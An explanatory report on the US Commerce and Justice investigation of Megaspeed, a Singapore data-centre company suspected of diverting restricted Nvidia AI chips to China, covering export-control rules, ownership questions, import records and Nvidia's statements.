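# The US investigation of Megaspeed and Nvidia's contact with investigators

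## The chips, the export rules and the two departments

On 9 November 2026 the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department had stopped investigating Megaspeed, a customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the agents on the case in August 2025. The Justice Department took over the case. Stanciuc (2026) summarised the report the same day in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, writing that some officials thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case by giving a future defendant something to use against the prosecution. The two departments responded on 17 November in a joint statement on the Justice Department's website (Department of Justice, 2026). They wrote that Justice took the lead after Commerce's agents had inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, and that inaccurate information was circulating. They did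 not specify which information was inaccurate, and they mentioned neither the lawyer nor a halt. The reason the Justice Department took over is disputed.

Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company that Alice Huang led in 2024. It spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. US officials suspect that some of the equipment reached China illegally, while Nvidia has denied that Megaspeed has ties to China. On 8 December 2026, Chastain (2026) reported in *DOJ Targets Alleged NVIDIA Chip Pipeline to China Involving Megaspeed* that prosecutors now allege Megaspeed and its Chinese customers evaded the export rules to get restricted technology. Whether anyone broke the law depends on what Megaspeed bought, where the equipment went, who used it and which rules applied at the time.

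### The chips and the reason for the controls

An advanced AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were originally designed for video games. Training an AI model requires repeatedly multiplying and adding billions of numbers, and a GPU does thousands of these calculations in parallel, while an ordinary processor does only a few. A GPU's speed also depends on how fast it can fetch the numbers from memory, so the US rules measure both processing performance and memory bandwidth. Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Memory bandwidth is measured in gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of recent policy, has roughly 15,800 TPP and a bandwidth of roughly 4,800 gigabytes per second. The newer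 B200 has more than twice the TPP.

Buyers usually want servers rather than loose chips. These rack-mounted computers typically hold eight GPUs each, along with ordinary processors, memory and networking, and data centres link them together by the hundred or the thousand. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reconstructs one alleged smuggling attempt from court records. A defendant ordered 750 servers for $170 million, or about $227,000 each, and 600 of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The deal fell through because of a company's compliance checks.

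The US began to restrict these chips in October 2022. Officials wrote at the time that China could use them for "military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", as well as for intelligence work and surveillance. In December 2025, the Justice Department called them the "building blocks of AI superiority". China's embassy told Gerut that the US stretches the idea of national security too far and abuses export controls. Some in Washington object on commercial grounds, arguing that Chinese customers will stay on American technology if American firms sell to China under conditions. This view has gained support since 2025, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, made roughly that case in a January 2026 release from the Bureau of Industry and Security.

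The export controls made advanced chips scarce, and Greg Thomas, whose firm tracks grey-market chip sales, told Gerut that this made them almost irresistible to smugglers because "the money is just too good."

### What needs a licence

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers. Congress set the legal basis for the current system in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.

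Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item and its destination. The controls cover chips above set performance levels and computers that contain them, while older and weaker chips go to China routinely. China, including Hong Kong, belongs to a group of countries under a US arms embargo, and the rules treat Macau the same way. The controls still apply after the goods leave the United States. If a company in Singapore lawfully receives a controlled server and later ships it to Shanghai, the second shipment is a "reexport" and needs its own licence. Diversion means sending controlled goods to a destination or user other than the one declared or permitted. According to Gerut, the usual method is to use a front company in a third country and false papers about the end user.

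Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operates. After exporters asked in 2026 whether this still applied, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A seller therefore needed a licence to supply a Singapore firm with a Chinese parent, but generally not to supply other Singapore firms, because the US enforced no licence requirement for Singapore as a destination. The Biden administration had issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce it.

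On 19 November 2026, a new BIS rule began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for many US-owned buyers. BIS cited the risk of diversion. The law firm Morrison Foerster analysed the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule came far too late to govern Megaspeed's earlier purchases.

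A seller's duty depends on what it knows. Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and officials may infer that awareness if the seller deliberately avoids the facts. BIS publishes a list of warning signs, such as a customer who will not discuss the end use or an order that does not fit the buyer's line of business. A seller who sees one has to look into it and, if the doubt remains, should either hold the shipment or go to BIS. Once a seller knows that a violation has happened or is about to, it may not sell, ship, finance or service the goods. A supplier is therefore not automatically guilty when its customer diverts chips, but avoiding questions does not protect it. Nvidia told Gerut that it gives no service or support to diverted systems.

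Remote access means using chips in a data centre abroad over a network, without the chips crossing a border. BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity this way was not an export, and repeated the view in 2014. Before November 2026, US rules therefore did not bar a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia from renting its chips to Chinese customers, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Tom's Hardware described the allegation against Megaspeed as being that it either made processors available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Of the two, only re-exporting them without a licence was a violation under BIS's earlier view.

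The November 2026 rule narrows that gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies getting around the controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. That is about 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers, which is small for a commercial AI data centre. Operators who already exceed the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable", so a court may yet have to decide which arrangements were lawful before November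 2026.

### What US companies may sell to China at the end of 2026

The first export controls date from 7 October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, to fit within the limits. The Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025 and let H20 sales resume three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025).

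The larger change came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. A rule later put this into effect (JD Supra). Hours before the announcement, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network smuggling the same chips. Seven senators cited the smuggling case in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They objected that the sales would help China's military and AI companies, and that American startups and universities were already competing for a limited supply.

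The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, sets out the detailed terms. BIS now decides applications for China case by case if the chips are below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second. It previously applied a "presumption of denial", refusing applications unless it had a strong reason to approve them. The H200 is below both limits and the B200 is below neither. The seller must certify that exports will not delay American orders and that its total shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to US customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places.

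The rule's easier review applies only to exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial remains for a Chinese company's branch in a country such as Singapore, and for anyone re-exporting chips to China from a third country. Even if the easing had come two years earlier, it would not have helped a Singapore data-centre operator that wanted to send its servers on to China.

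Nvidia sold few H200s to China at first, despite having permission. On 24 February 2026, a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). On 14 July, Kessler described the amount as a "very small quantity", Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Sales were slow partly because Beijing requires its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries under those licences came only in August. Sales then jumped, and in the quarter that ended on 25 October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200.

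Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November 2026 that the company was no longer shipping these products to China but gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted the board's new chair, Harvey Jones, on how national security was changing the company's market, which suggests a reason but does not confirm one. Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). The changes that Morrison Foerster lists in the November rule do not include the H200 policy. As of December 2026, a US company may sell H200-class chips to a buyer in China if it gets a licence, and should expect a refusal for anything stronger. Nvidia was not making such sales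 as of its last public statement, in November.

### Who does what

BIS handles most export control work. It drafts the rules, decides licence applications and keeps the Entity List, the public list of parties to which controlled US goods may not go without a licence. Its agents investigate suspected violations, including through end-use checks, in which officials visit a site to see whether exported goods are at the location and with the party named in the paperwork. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had, unusually, written the November 2026 rule, but it did not explain why.

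When BIS finds a violation, it can impose a civil penalty, and for many violations it does not have to prove that the company meant to break the law. The 2018 Act caps the penalty at twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. In February 2026, BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, the maximum of $252 million for illegal shipments to China worth $126 million.

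BIS agents can gather evidence for a criminal case, but only the Justice Department can bring one. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, and an individual faces up to 20 years in prison for each violation. The two departments often work on the same conduct. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, signed a plea agreement and agreed to pay $95 million, split between a BIS penalty and Justice Department fines and forfeitures. In their joint statement the departments counted seventeen defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

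The people in the dispute hold these offices:

| Person | Office | Place in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Howard Lutnick | Secretary of Commerce | Heads the department that opened the investigation in 2024 |
| Jeffrey Kessler | Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security | Heads BIS and reports to Lutnick |
| Todd Blanche | Attorney General in November 2026; Deputy Attorney General in 2025 | Heads the department that now leads the criminal investigation |
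| Tim Teter | Executive vice president, general counsel and secretary of Nvidia | Contacted the BIS agents in 2025 |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia | Has acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang |
| Alice Huang | Former Megaspeed executive | Was its chief executive when BIS agents interviewed her in June 2025; no relation to Jensen Huang |

Jensen Huang resigned in mid-November 2026, so Kress spoke for Nvidia on the 17th. The company reinstated Huang on 23 November, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). Before the New York Times report, Congress had already questioned Teter and the head of the board's audit committee about Nvidia's compliance with the export rules and the accuracy of its public statements on diversion, in a letter of 1 June 2026 published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

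## Diversion: what Megaspeed is suspected of

US officials suspect that Megaspeed bought advanced chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and that some of them went on to China, which the company denies. That would be diversion, which can involve the wrong destination, as when a server is moved from Malaysia to Shanghai. It can also involve the wrong user, as when a server stays in Malaysia but really belongs to a Beijing company behind a front. Both kinds matter equally here because much of the suspicion concerns who owns Megaspeed, although reporters and politicians usually mean the first.

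### What diversion is not

Remote access does not involve moving hardware. The New York Times investigation *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) first made the suspicion public. It describes the data centres that Chinese companies have built in Southeast Asia for remote access as a legal grey area.

Resale can also be lawful. A data-centre company may sell surplus servers to another firm nearby. Before November 2026, a Malaysian company generally needed no US licence to sell to another Malaysian company, provided the buyer had no Chinese parent and the seller did not know the buyer would send the goods to China. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule also covers chips that change hands within Malaysia, so such a sale may now need a licence.

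Transshipment means moving goods through an intermediate country on the way to their destination. It is common, and it is lawful if the shipping papers list the real destination and the seller has any licence it needs. It becomes a method of diversion when the papers list the intermediate country as the final destination. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the US had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship".

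C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that works from public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Its count does not separate diversion from transshipment, but the chips needed a US licence to enter China either way. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, a tiny fraction of Megaspeed's purchases. C4ADS thinks the true volume is higher, because it counted only chips named in the documents.

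### Three test cases

Until 19 November 2026, a data centre in Malaysia could generally rent its chips to a Chinese AI company lawfully. The exception was when the data-centre company bought the chips on the Chinese customer's behalf. Washington introduced rules against that in 2023, and the New York Times noted that remote service could be unlawful under them. It is hard to say how much a customer has to pay for or control before a purchase counts as its own. An operator that now exceeds the November rule's limit on serving Chinese companies without a licence breaks the rules, but it has not diverted any chips if they are still at the location, and with the company, listed in the paperwork.

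Moving servers declared for Malaysia on to China is unlawful unless someone holds a licence for the second leg. In early 2025 Singapore charged three people over roughly this conduct. According to a letter from Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, published by Senator Cotton's office (2026), the three had allegedly falsified paperwork to hide that Nvidia chips officially meant for Malaysia were going to China. Finding the servers in China doesn't show who is responsible, because the original seller may have known about the diversion or may have believed false papers.

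In the last case, a Chinese-owned company sets up a subsidiary in Singapore, and the subsidiary buys restricted chips for a data centre in Malaysia. Under the 2023 rule on Chinese parents, the seller needs a licence even if the chips never enter China. If the subsidiary hides its parent, the chips reach an undeclared user, which is diversion even if nobody reroutes them. If it discloses the parent and the seller ships without a licence, the sale is unlicensed but is not diversion.

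The rules differ for a Chinese company's subsidiary inside the United States, because a domestic sale is not an export. Legal experts told the New York Times that Aivres Systems, a California server maker, could buy Nvidia chips freely for this reason, although its parent, Inspur, is on the Entity List. When Aivres ships the servers abroad, the export rules apply to it as they do to any other exporter.

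Ownership could therefore be the most important question for Megaspeed. If it was really owned by a Chinese company, its unlicensed purchases of restricted chips would have been illegal from the start, and investigators would not need to find any chips in China to prove a violation.

### Who owns Megaspeed

Megaspeed was the Singapore operation of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company, until 2023, when 7Road split it off and it changed its name from 7Road International. The New York Times found that 7Road's owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments. Alice Huang had previously been executive director of a Shanghai fund that invested in 7Road. Corporate filings list her as Megaspeed's managing director only for its first eight months, but BIS agents interviewed her as its chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left that August.

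On paper, Megaspeed belongs to a shell company owned by James Tan, a Singaporean who is also Megaspeed's director. He is based in Shanghai, according to business records and a social media account. At the shell company's address, reporters found an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach Tan. When the reporters visited Megaspeed's office in Singapore, two employees were there. A human resources manager at the office said that most of the directors were based in China and seldom came, and that most of the clients were Chinese.

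None of this is illegal in itself. A Singaporean living in Shanghai may own a Singapore company that has Chinese clients. Nvidia's compliance team looked into Megaspeed and concluded that its owner was "based and headquartered outside China, with no China shareholders". That establishes who holds the shares on paper, but not who controls the shareholder or who provided the money. C4ADS wrote in September 2026 only that Megaspeed's ultimate beneficial owners, the people behind the named shareholders, "may have ties" to China. The licence rule also covers any company headquartered in China, so the directors' location might count against Megaspeed even if Tan is its true owner.

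Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, told the New York Times that Megaspeed raised "many red flags", including its ownership claims and possible ties to sanctioned companies. But Nvidia officials said it had raised none. They saw it as a newcomer to cloud computing that would compete with American firms for business.

### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in early 2024 and used it for much of its buying. Between June 2024 and June 2025, Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, according to records that the New York Times obtained from ImportGenius, a trade-data company. One entry, for 27 June 2024, lists $25.4 million of servers with Nvidia's H800 chips, flown from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The address on the shipping records was a dilapidated storefront with a construction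 company's sign outside.

Aivres supplied most of this equipment. Reuters later reviewed Megaspeed's internal contract approvals and listed the largest in a factbox, which The Straits Times ran as *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Speedmatrix's orders from Aivres included 2,362 servers with H100 chips for $578 million, 2,248 servers with H200 chips for $547 million and, in July 2025, 249 modules with the newer GB300 chips for $804 million. Nvidia told Reuters in December 2026 that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

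The totals reported for Megaspeed's dealings measure different things. The New York Times and Reuters published totals, Bloomberg calculated another in 2025 that Crypto News Navigator repeated, and YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) gives a later one.

| Total | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | June 2024 to June 2025 | Speedmatrix's imports of restricted Nvidia technology | The New York Times |
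| At least $4.6 billion (136,000 GPUs) | 2023 to November 2025 | Nvidia hardware in Malaysian and Indonesian customs records | Crypto News Navigator, from Bloomberg |
| At least $4.8 billion | June 2024 to February 2026 | Equipment containing Nvidia technology, from trade records | YAC News |
| About $13.3 billion | 2024 and 2025 | 110 internal contract entries, including deposits, loans and overlapping deals | The Straits Times, from Reuters |

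The figure of at least $4.8 billion is probably the best estimate of Megaspeed's purchases, since it comes from trade records and extends to the latest date. It includes whole servers and other equipment, so the chips alone cost less. The $13.3 billion figure counts some of the same business more than once, and Reuters could not establish which deals the parties had completed, so it is not a total of purchases.

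### What import records can prove

A customs entry lists the importer, the exporter, the goods, their declared value and the ports they passed through. With enough entries, a reporter can establish that a company bought a lot of restricted hardware, when and from whom. But import records alone cannot prove diversion. A server that goes straight into a data centre has the same import record as one that leaves for China the next day, and a smuggler is unlikely to file an honest export declaration.

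They are more useful alongside a count of the chips in the company's data centres. If a company has imported 100,000 chips and its data centres hold 50,000, the other 50,000 might be in a warehouse until a new building has power, with a lawful buyer, or in China. Investigators who know about the gap can ask where the other chips are, and the company should be able to answer with serial numbers and locations.

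Import records can also correct earlier reporting. In October 2025 the New York Times wrote that Megaspeed had stopped receiving advanced chips by late July, and Nvidia confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months. Bloomberg later found that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, into Malaysia in November 2025, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia says it had banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed five months earlier. The imports may be deliveries from the $804 million order of July 2025, since the chips are the same and the values are close. Many buyers get Nvidia chips through hardware makers such as Aivres, so Nvidia's order records don't reliably show what a customer is still receiving.

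### The data centres and their Chinese customers

Megaspeed rented space for its machines mainly in Malaysia, including in the Nusajaya and Sedenak technology parks, and had projects in Indonesia and Thailand. The internal records include a May 2025 agreement with YTL DC South, a Malaysian operator, for 96 megawatts over seven years at $897 million, and an August 2025 proposal for another 100 megawatts elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the investment firm Bain Capital, ended Megaspeed's contract in Malaysia after the US investigation began and gave 68.4 megawatts to another cloud company.

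Much of the computing power seems to have been for Chinese companies. Some of the largest entries in Megaspeed's records concern Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440 systems, all with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both entries were for amendments to an agreement that lets a customer use chips in data centres abroad without buying the hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carries Reuters' main report.

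The deposits come to about $3.45 million per system. Megaspeed's July order from Aivres works out at about $3.2 million per GB300 module. If the units are comparable, Apex paid roughly the full price of the machines in advance. This would help explain how Megaspeed, a three-year-old company, could afford billions of dollars' worth of hardware, which the New York Times had been unable to find out. It would also give a prosecutor some basis for arguing that Megaspeed bought the chips on Alibaba's behalf.

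I would not put much weight on that argument without more evidence. The deposits were refundable, and large customers often pay early for scarce capacity. The documents do not name the end users or show any hardware reaching China, and Reuters could not establish whether the companies had obtained any licences they needed. Alibaba has said Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

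### The reporting of late 2025

The New York Times revealed on 9 October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating Megaspeed, and Singapore's police confirmed to the paper that they were investigating the company too. Its reporters had visited sites in four countries, interviewed more than 30 people and compared shipping records with company registrations and with what they found at the registered addresses. The article's main evidence of possible diversion was that a US official visiting a Malaysian data centre in September 2024 had found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. People familiar with that inspection said officials suspected, without conclusive evidence, that some chips had gone on to China.

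Megaspeed told the newspaper that it was "operating fully in compliance with all applicable laws", including US export controls, and declined to comment further. It has kept to that position since.

Four days later, Senator Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking the department to investigate Megaspeed, including its ownership and any ties to US chip companies (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). Cotton took his facts about Megaspeed from the New York Times article but was much more certain than its reporters, calling the matter "yet another case of diversion". The letter is evidence of political pressure on Commerce, which had already been investigating for a year, but it contains no new evidence against Megaspeed.

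Bloomberg's feature of 22 December 2025 compared Megaspeed's imports with the chips Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centres. Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more, according to the summary in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Storage might explain the gap, but remote access cannot, because a chip that a Chinese customer rents is still in the data centre. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China, Thairath Online reported. Megaspeed again denied wrongdoing and referred further questions to Nvidia.

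In November 2026 Bloomberg reported again on the chip numbers. According to Stanciuc's account, Nvidia had told US officials that its hardware partners sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually did. Nvidia had also told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on those two. An undercount by Nvidia weakens any assurance based on its inventory, but it does not mean that Megaspeed diverted anything.

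Stanciuc noted on 2 December, in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (2026), that The New York Times had since traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to firms tied to Alice Huang. Six days later, prosecutors alleged that a group of defendants had diverted servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others, in a scheme involving about $2.5 billion of equipment, according to ChinaTechNews' *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026). No court has yet tested that allegation.

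### How Nvidia's statements changed

In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He argued that nobody could carry off a system with Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in a backpack, because it weighs nearly two tons. He also said that customers knew diversion was forbidden and monitored themselves carefully because they wanted to keep buying.

Neither point is very strong. Freight companies move heavy machines all the time, and Speedmatrix had received $25 million of servers by air the year before. Fear of losing access to Nvidia's chips would deter a customer that wanted them for its own data centre, but not a front company set up to resell them.

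Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren returned to these remarks in a March 2026 letter to Lutnick, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. They wrote that public reporting at the time had contradicted Jensen Huang, since Singapore was already investigating chip diversion and Malaysia's GPU imports had risen by more than 3,000 percent in a year. They asked Commerce to determine whether Nvidia's statements were materially false or misleading. That depends partly on what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed. According to the New York Times, US officials had told the company of their concerns after the September 2024 visit. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, later told lawmakers that US authorities had asked for records related to Megaspeed in late 2024. A request for records is not evidence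 of diversion, so the May statement could have been literally true, but it was very confident given that investigators were asking Nvidia questions about the subject.

Nvidia's later statements were more specific. In October 2025, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said that the company's employees had just visited Megaspeed again and "found no evidence of diversion". He described Megaspeed as "running a small commercial cloud". Tom's Hardware later noted that Megaspeed was by then Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. In mid-November, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December, it said that it had checked more warehouses and that they held the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it had found there. This may fully explain the gap, but outsiders cannot tell without the number.

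David Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, testified to Congress that "there is chip smuggling, it is going on", and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that the cases his bureau caught might be "just the tip of the iceberg". Epoch AI, a research group, added up the public allegations of diverted or missing chips to the end of 2025. The total was equivalent to almost 300,000 of Nvidia's H100s, or about a quarter of the computing power that China is estimated to have imported legally or produced itself. Epoch AI cautions that courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations, and that its figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

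On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). This reversed the May 2025 position on smuggling in general. His statement was not an admission that Megaspeed had diverted chips, or that Nvidia had known of any diversion when it sold them.

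## How Commerce investigated Megaspeed

Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, and the last step it has made public came in June 2025. Three kinds of source, each with a weakness, describe what happened in between. The Commerce and Justice Departments gave a few dated steps in a joint statement that the Department of Justice posted on 17 November 2026, when both were under criticism for their handling of the case. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, described other steps under oath on 2 December, but he relied on memory and has his own conduct to defend. Two House committees released his transcript five days later, with an index in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026). The remaining details come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

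| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, month not given | Commerce notices suspicious activity and opens an investigation | Joint statement |
| September 2024 | A US official finds Nvidia equipment in boxes at a Malaysian data centre | Unnamed people, through the New York Times |
| Late 2024 | A US authority asks for records related to Megaspeed, and Commerce carries out post-shipment checks | Teter's testimony |
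| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its no-sell list | Joint statement and an Nvidia spokesman; Teter could not confirm it |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers carry out an end-use check and interview Alice Huang | Joint statement |
| October 2025 | Teter orders Megaspeed onto the no-sell list | Teter's testimony |

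### Monitoring and the first checks

The departments did not describe the suspicious activity, but wrote that Commerce noticed it through "proactive monitoring" for chip diversion. Such monitoring usually starts with the electronic declarations that American exporters file for most valuable shipments, which list the goods, their value and the recipient. Analysts can search these for unusual patterns, such as a new company suddenly receiving tens of millions of dollars' worth of servers. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, fitted that pattern from June 2024, but nobody has confirmed that its shipments drew Commerce's attention.

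Monitoring can identify unusual buyers, but a lawful new data-centre company can look unusual too, because it has to buy a lot of hardware before it has much of a history. Monitoring also misses some trade. For example, a server assembled in Taiwan and shipped directly to Malaysia may fall under US export controls without anyone filing a US export declaration.

Officials therefore have to inspect in person, through what are called end-use checks. These can take place before the government grants a licence or after the goods arrive, when they are called post-shipment verifications. Nvidia knew in late 2024 that Commerce was carrying out post-shipment verifications on Megaspeed, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's index to Teter's testimony. The September visit to the Malaysian data centre may have been one of them, since the timing roughly fits, but no official has publicly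 connected the two. The visitor reportedly found equipment still in boxes, which is consistent with both ordinary storage and diversion.

The sources conflict on what Nvidia learned from this. Unnamed officials told the New York Times that they had passed their concerns to the company after the September visit. Teter testified that no one raised a concern about diversion, according to *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026), a Reuters report on the transcript carried by AsiaOne. Both accounts could be true if the officials spoke to other Nvidia employees and the message never reached Teter, or if they asked questions without using the word "diversion".

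### The requests for records

EconoTimes reported that Teter did not tell lawmakers which US authority had asked for Megaspeed records in late 2024. Commerce is the obvious candidate because it was already carrying out checks, but other agencies also collect information about chip sales.

The May 2025 request is better documented. The departments wrote that Commerce's investigators asked Nvidia for records of "direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed". The indirect sales, which went through server makers, mattered more because one of them, Aivres, was Speedmatrix's main supplier.

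The export regulations require companies to keep records of their exports for five years and produce them if BIS asks. Invoices, serial numbers, shipping addresses and emails can show what a supplier sold, when, and what the buyer said it would do with the goods. They can also show what the supplier knew, which its legal duty depends on.

Sales records stop at delivery, however, so they can't show where a server went afterwards. A supplier's information about indirect sales may also be incomplete. Teter confirmed that Nvidia can see who its server makers' customers are, according to the House committee's index. Even so, Nvidia gave US officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through partners that was 50,000 too low, Bloomberg found. It is not public whether Nvidia supplied that count in response to the May request.

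If Teter's recollection is right, the request for records gave Nvidia a reason, from late 2024, to look more closely at the customer, though it didn't oblige Nvidia to stop selling. Speedmatrix was still receiving restricted Nvidia equipment in the first half of 2025.

### The end-use check of June 2025

In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out what the departments called an "on-site, in-person, end-use check at Megaspeed". The departments did not say where the check took place, how many chips the agents counted or what they concluded.

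Megaspeed has its office in Singapore but kept its machines mainly in Malaysia, where Singaporean officers have no authority. The check therefore probably took place in Singapore. If so, the agents could have examined documents and questioned staff but would have seen few of the chips.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that import records list 30,000 chips for a company and officials count 10,000 at one of its data centres. The other 20,000 are not yet accounted for, but they are not necessarily missing. The company might explain that 12,000 are in a second data centre, 5,000 are in a warehouse and 3,000 went to a local buyer. Officials would then have to visit the second data centre, open the crates in the warehouse and ask the buyer to produce its chips. If all the chips are there, the company has diverted none. Officials who stopped after the first visit would know only that a third of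 the chips were at that site on that day.

A fuller count can still be wrong. In the same invented case, officials might count the first site on Monday and the second on Friday without noting serial numbers. If the company moved 4,000 chips from the first site to the second on Wednesday, officials would count them twice. Officials can also miss chips if the supplier underreports its sales. If it reports selling 20,000 chips when it sold 30,000, officials who find 20,000 will think they have found them all. An undercount like the one Bloomberg reported could have this effect.

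Even a perfect count of the chips can't rule out diversion to the wrong user. To rule that out, investigators need to trace the money and find out who is in control.

Officials also need access, which the host government and the company can limit. US agents have no police powers in Malaysia. It seems they could not have relied on a Malaysian register of chips either. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, was still asking Washington for a list of companies that had bought Nvidia chips, so that Malaysia could create records and monitor whether the chips moved on.

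### The interview with Alice Huang

During the June check, agents interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. In an interview, agents can ask who put up the money, who chose the chips and who the customers were, which they cannot learn by counting servers. Even false answers can help investigators, who can compare them with documents, and lying to federal agents can itself be a crime. But US agents cannot compel a person in another country to answer, and the departments have not published what Alice Huang told them.

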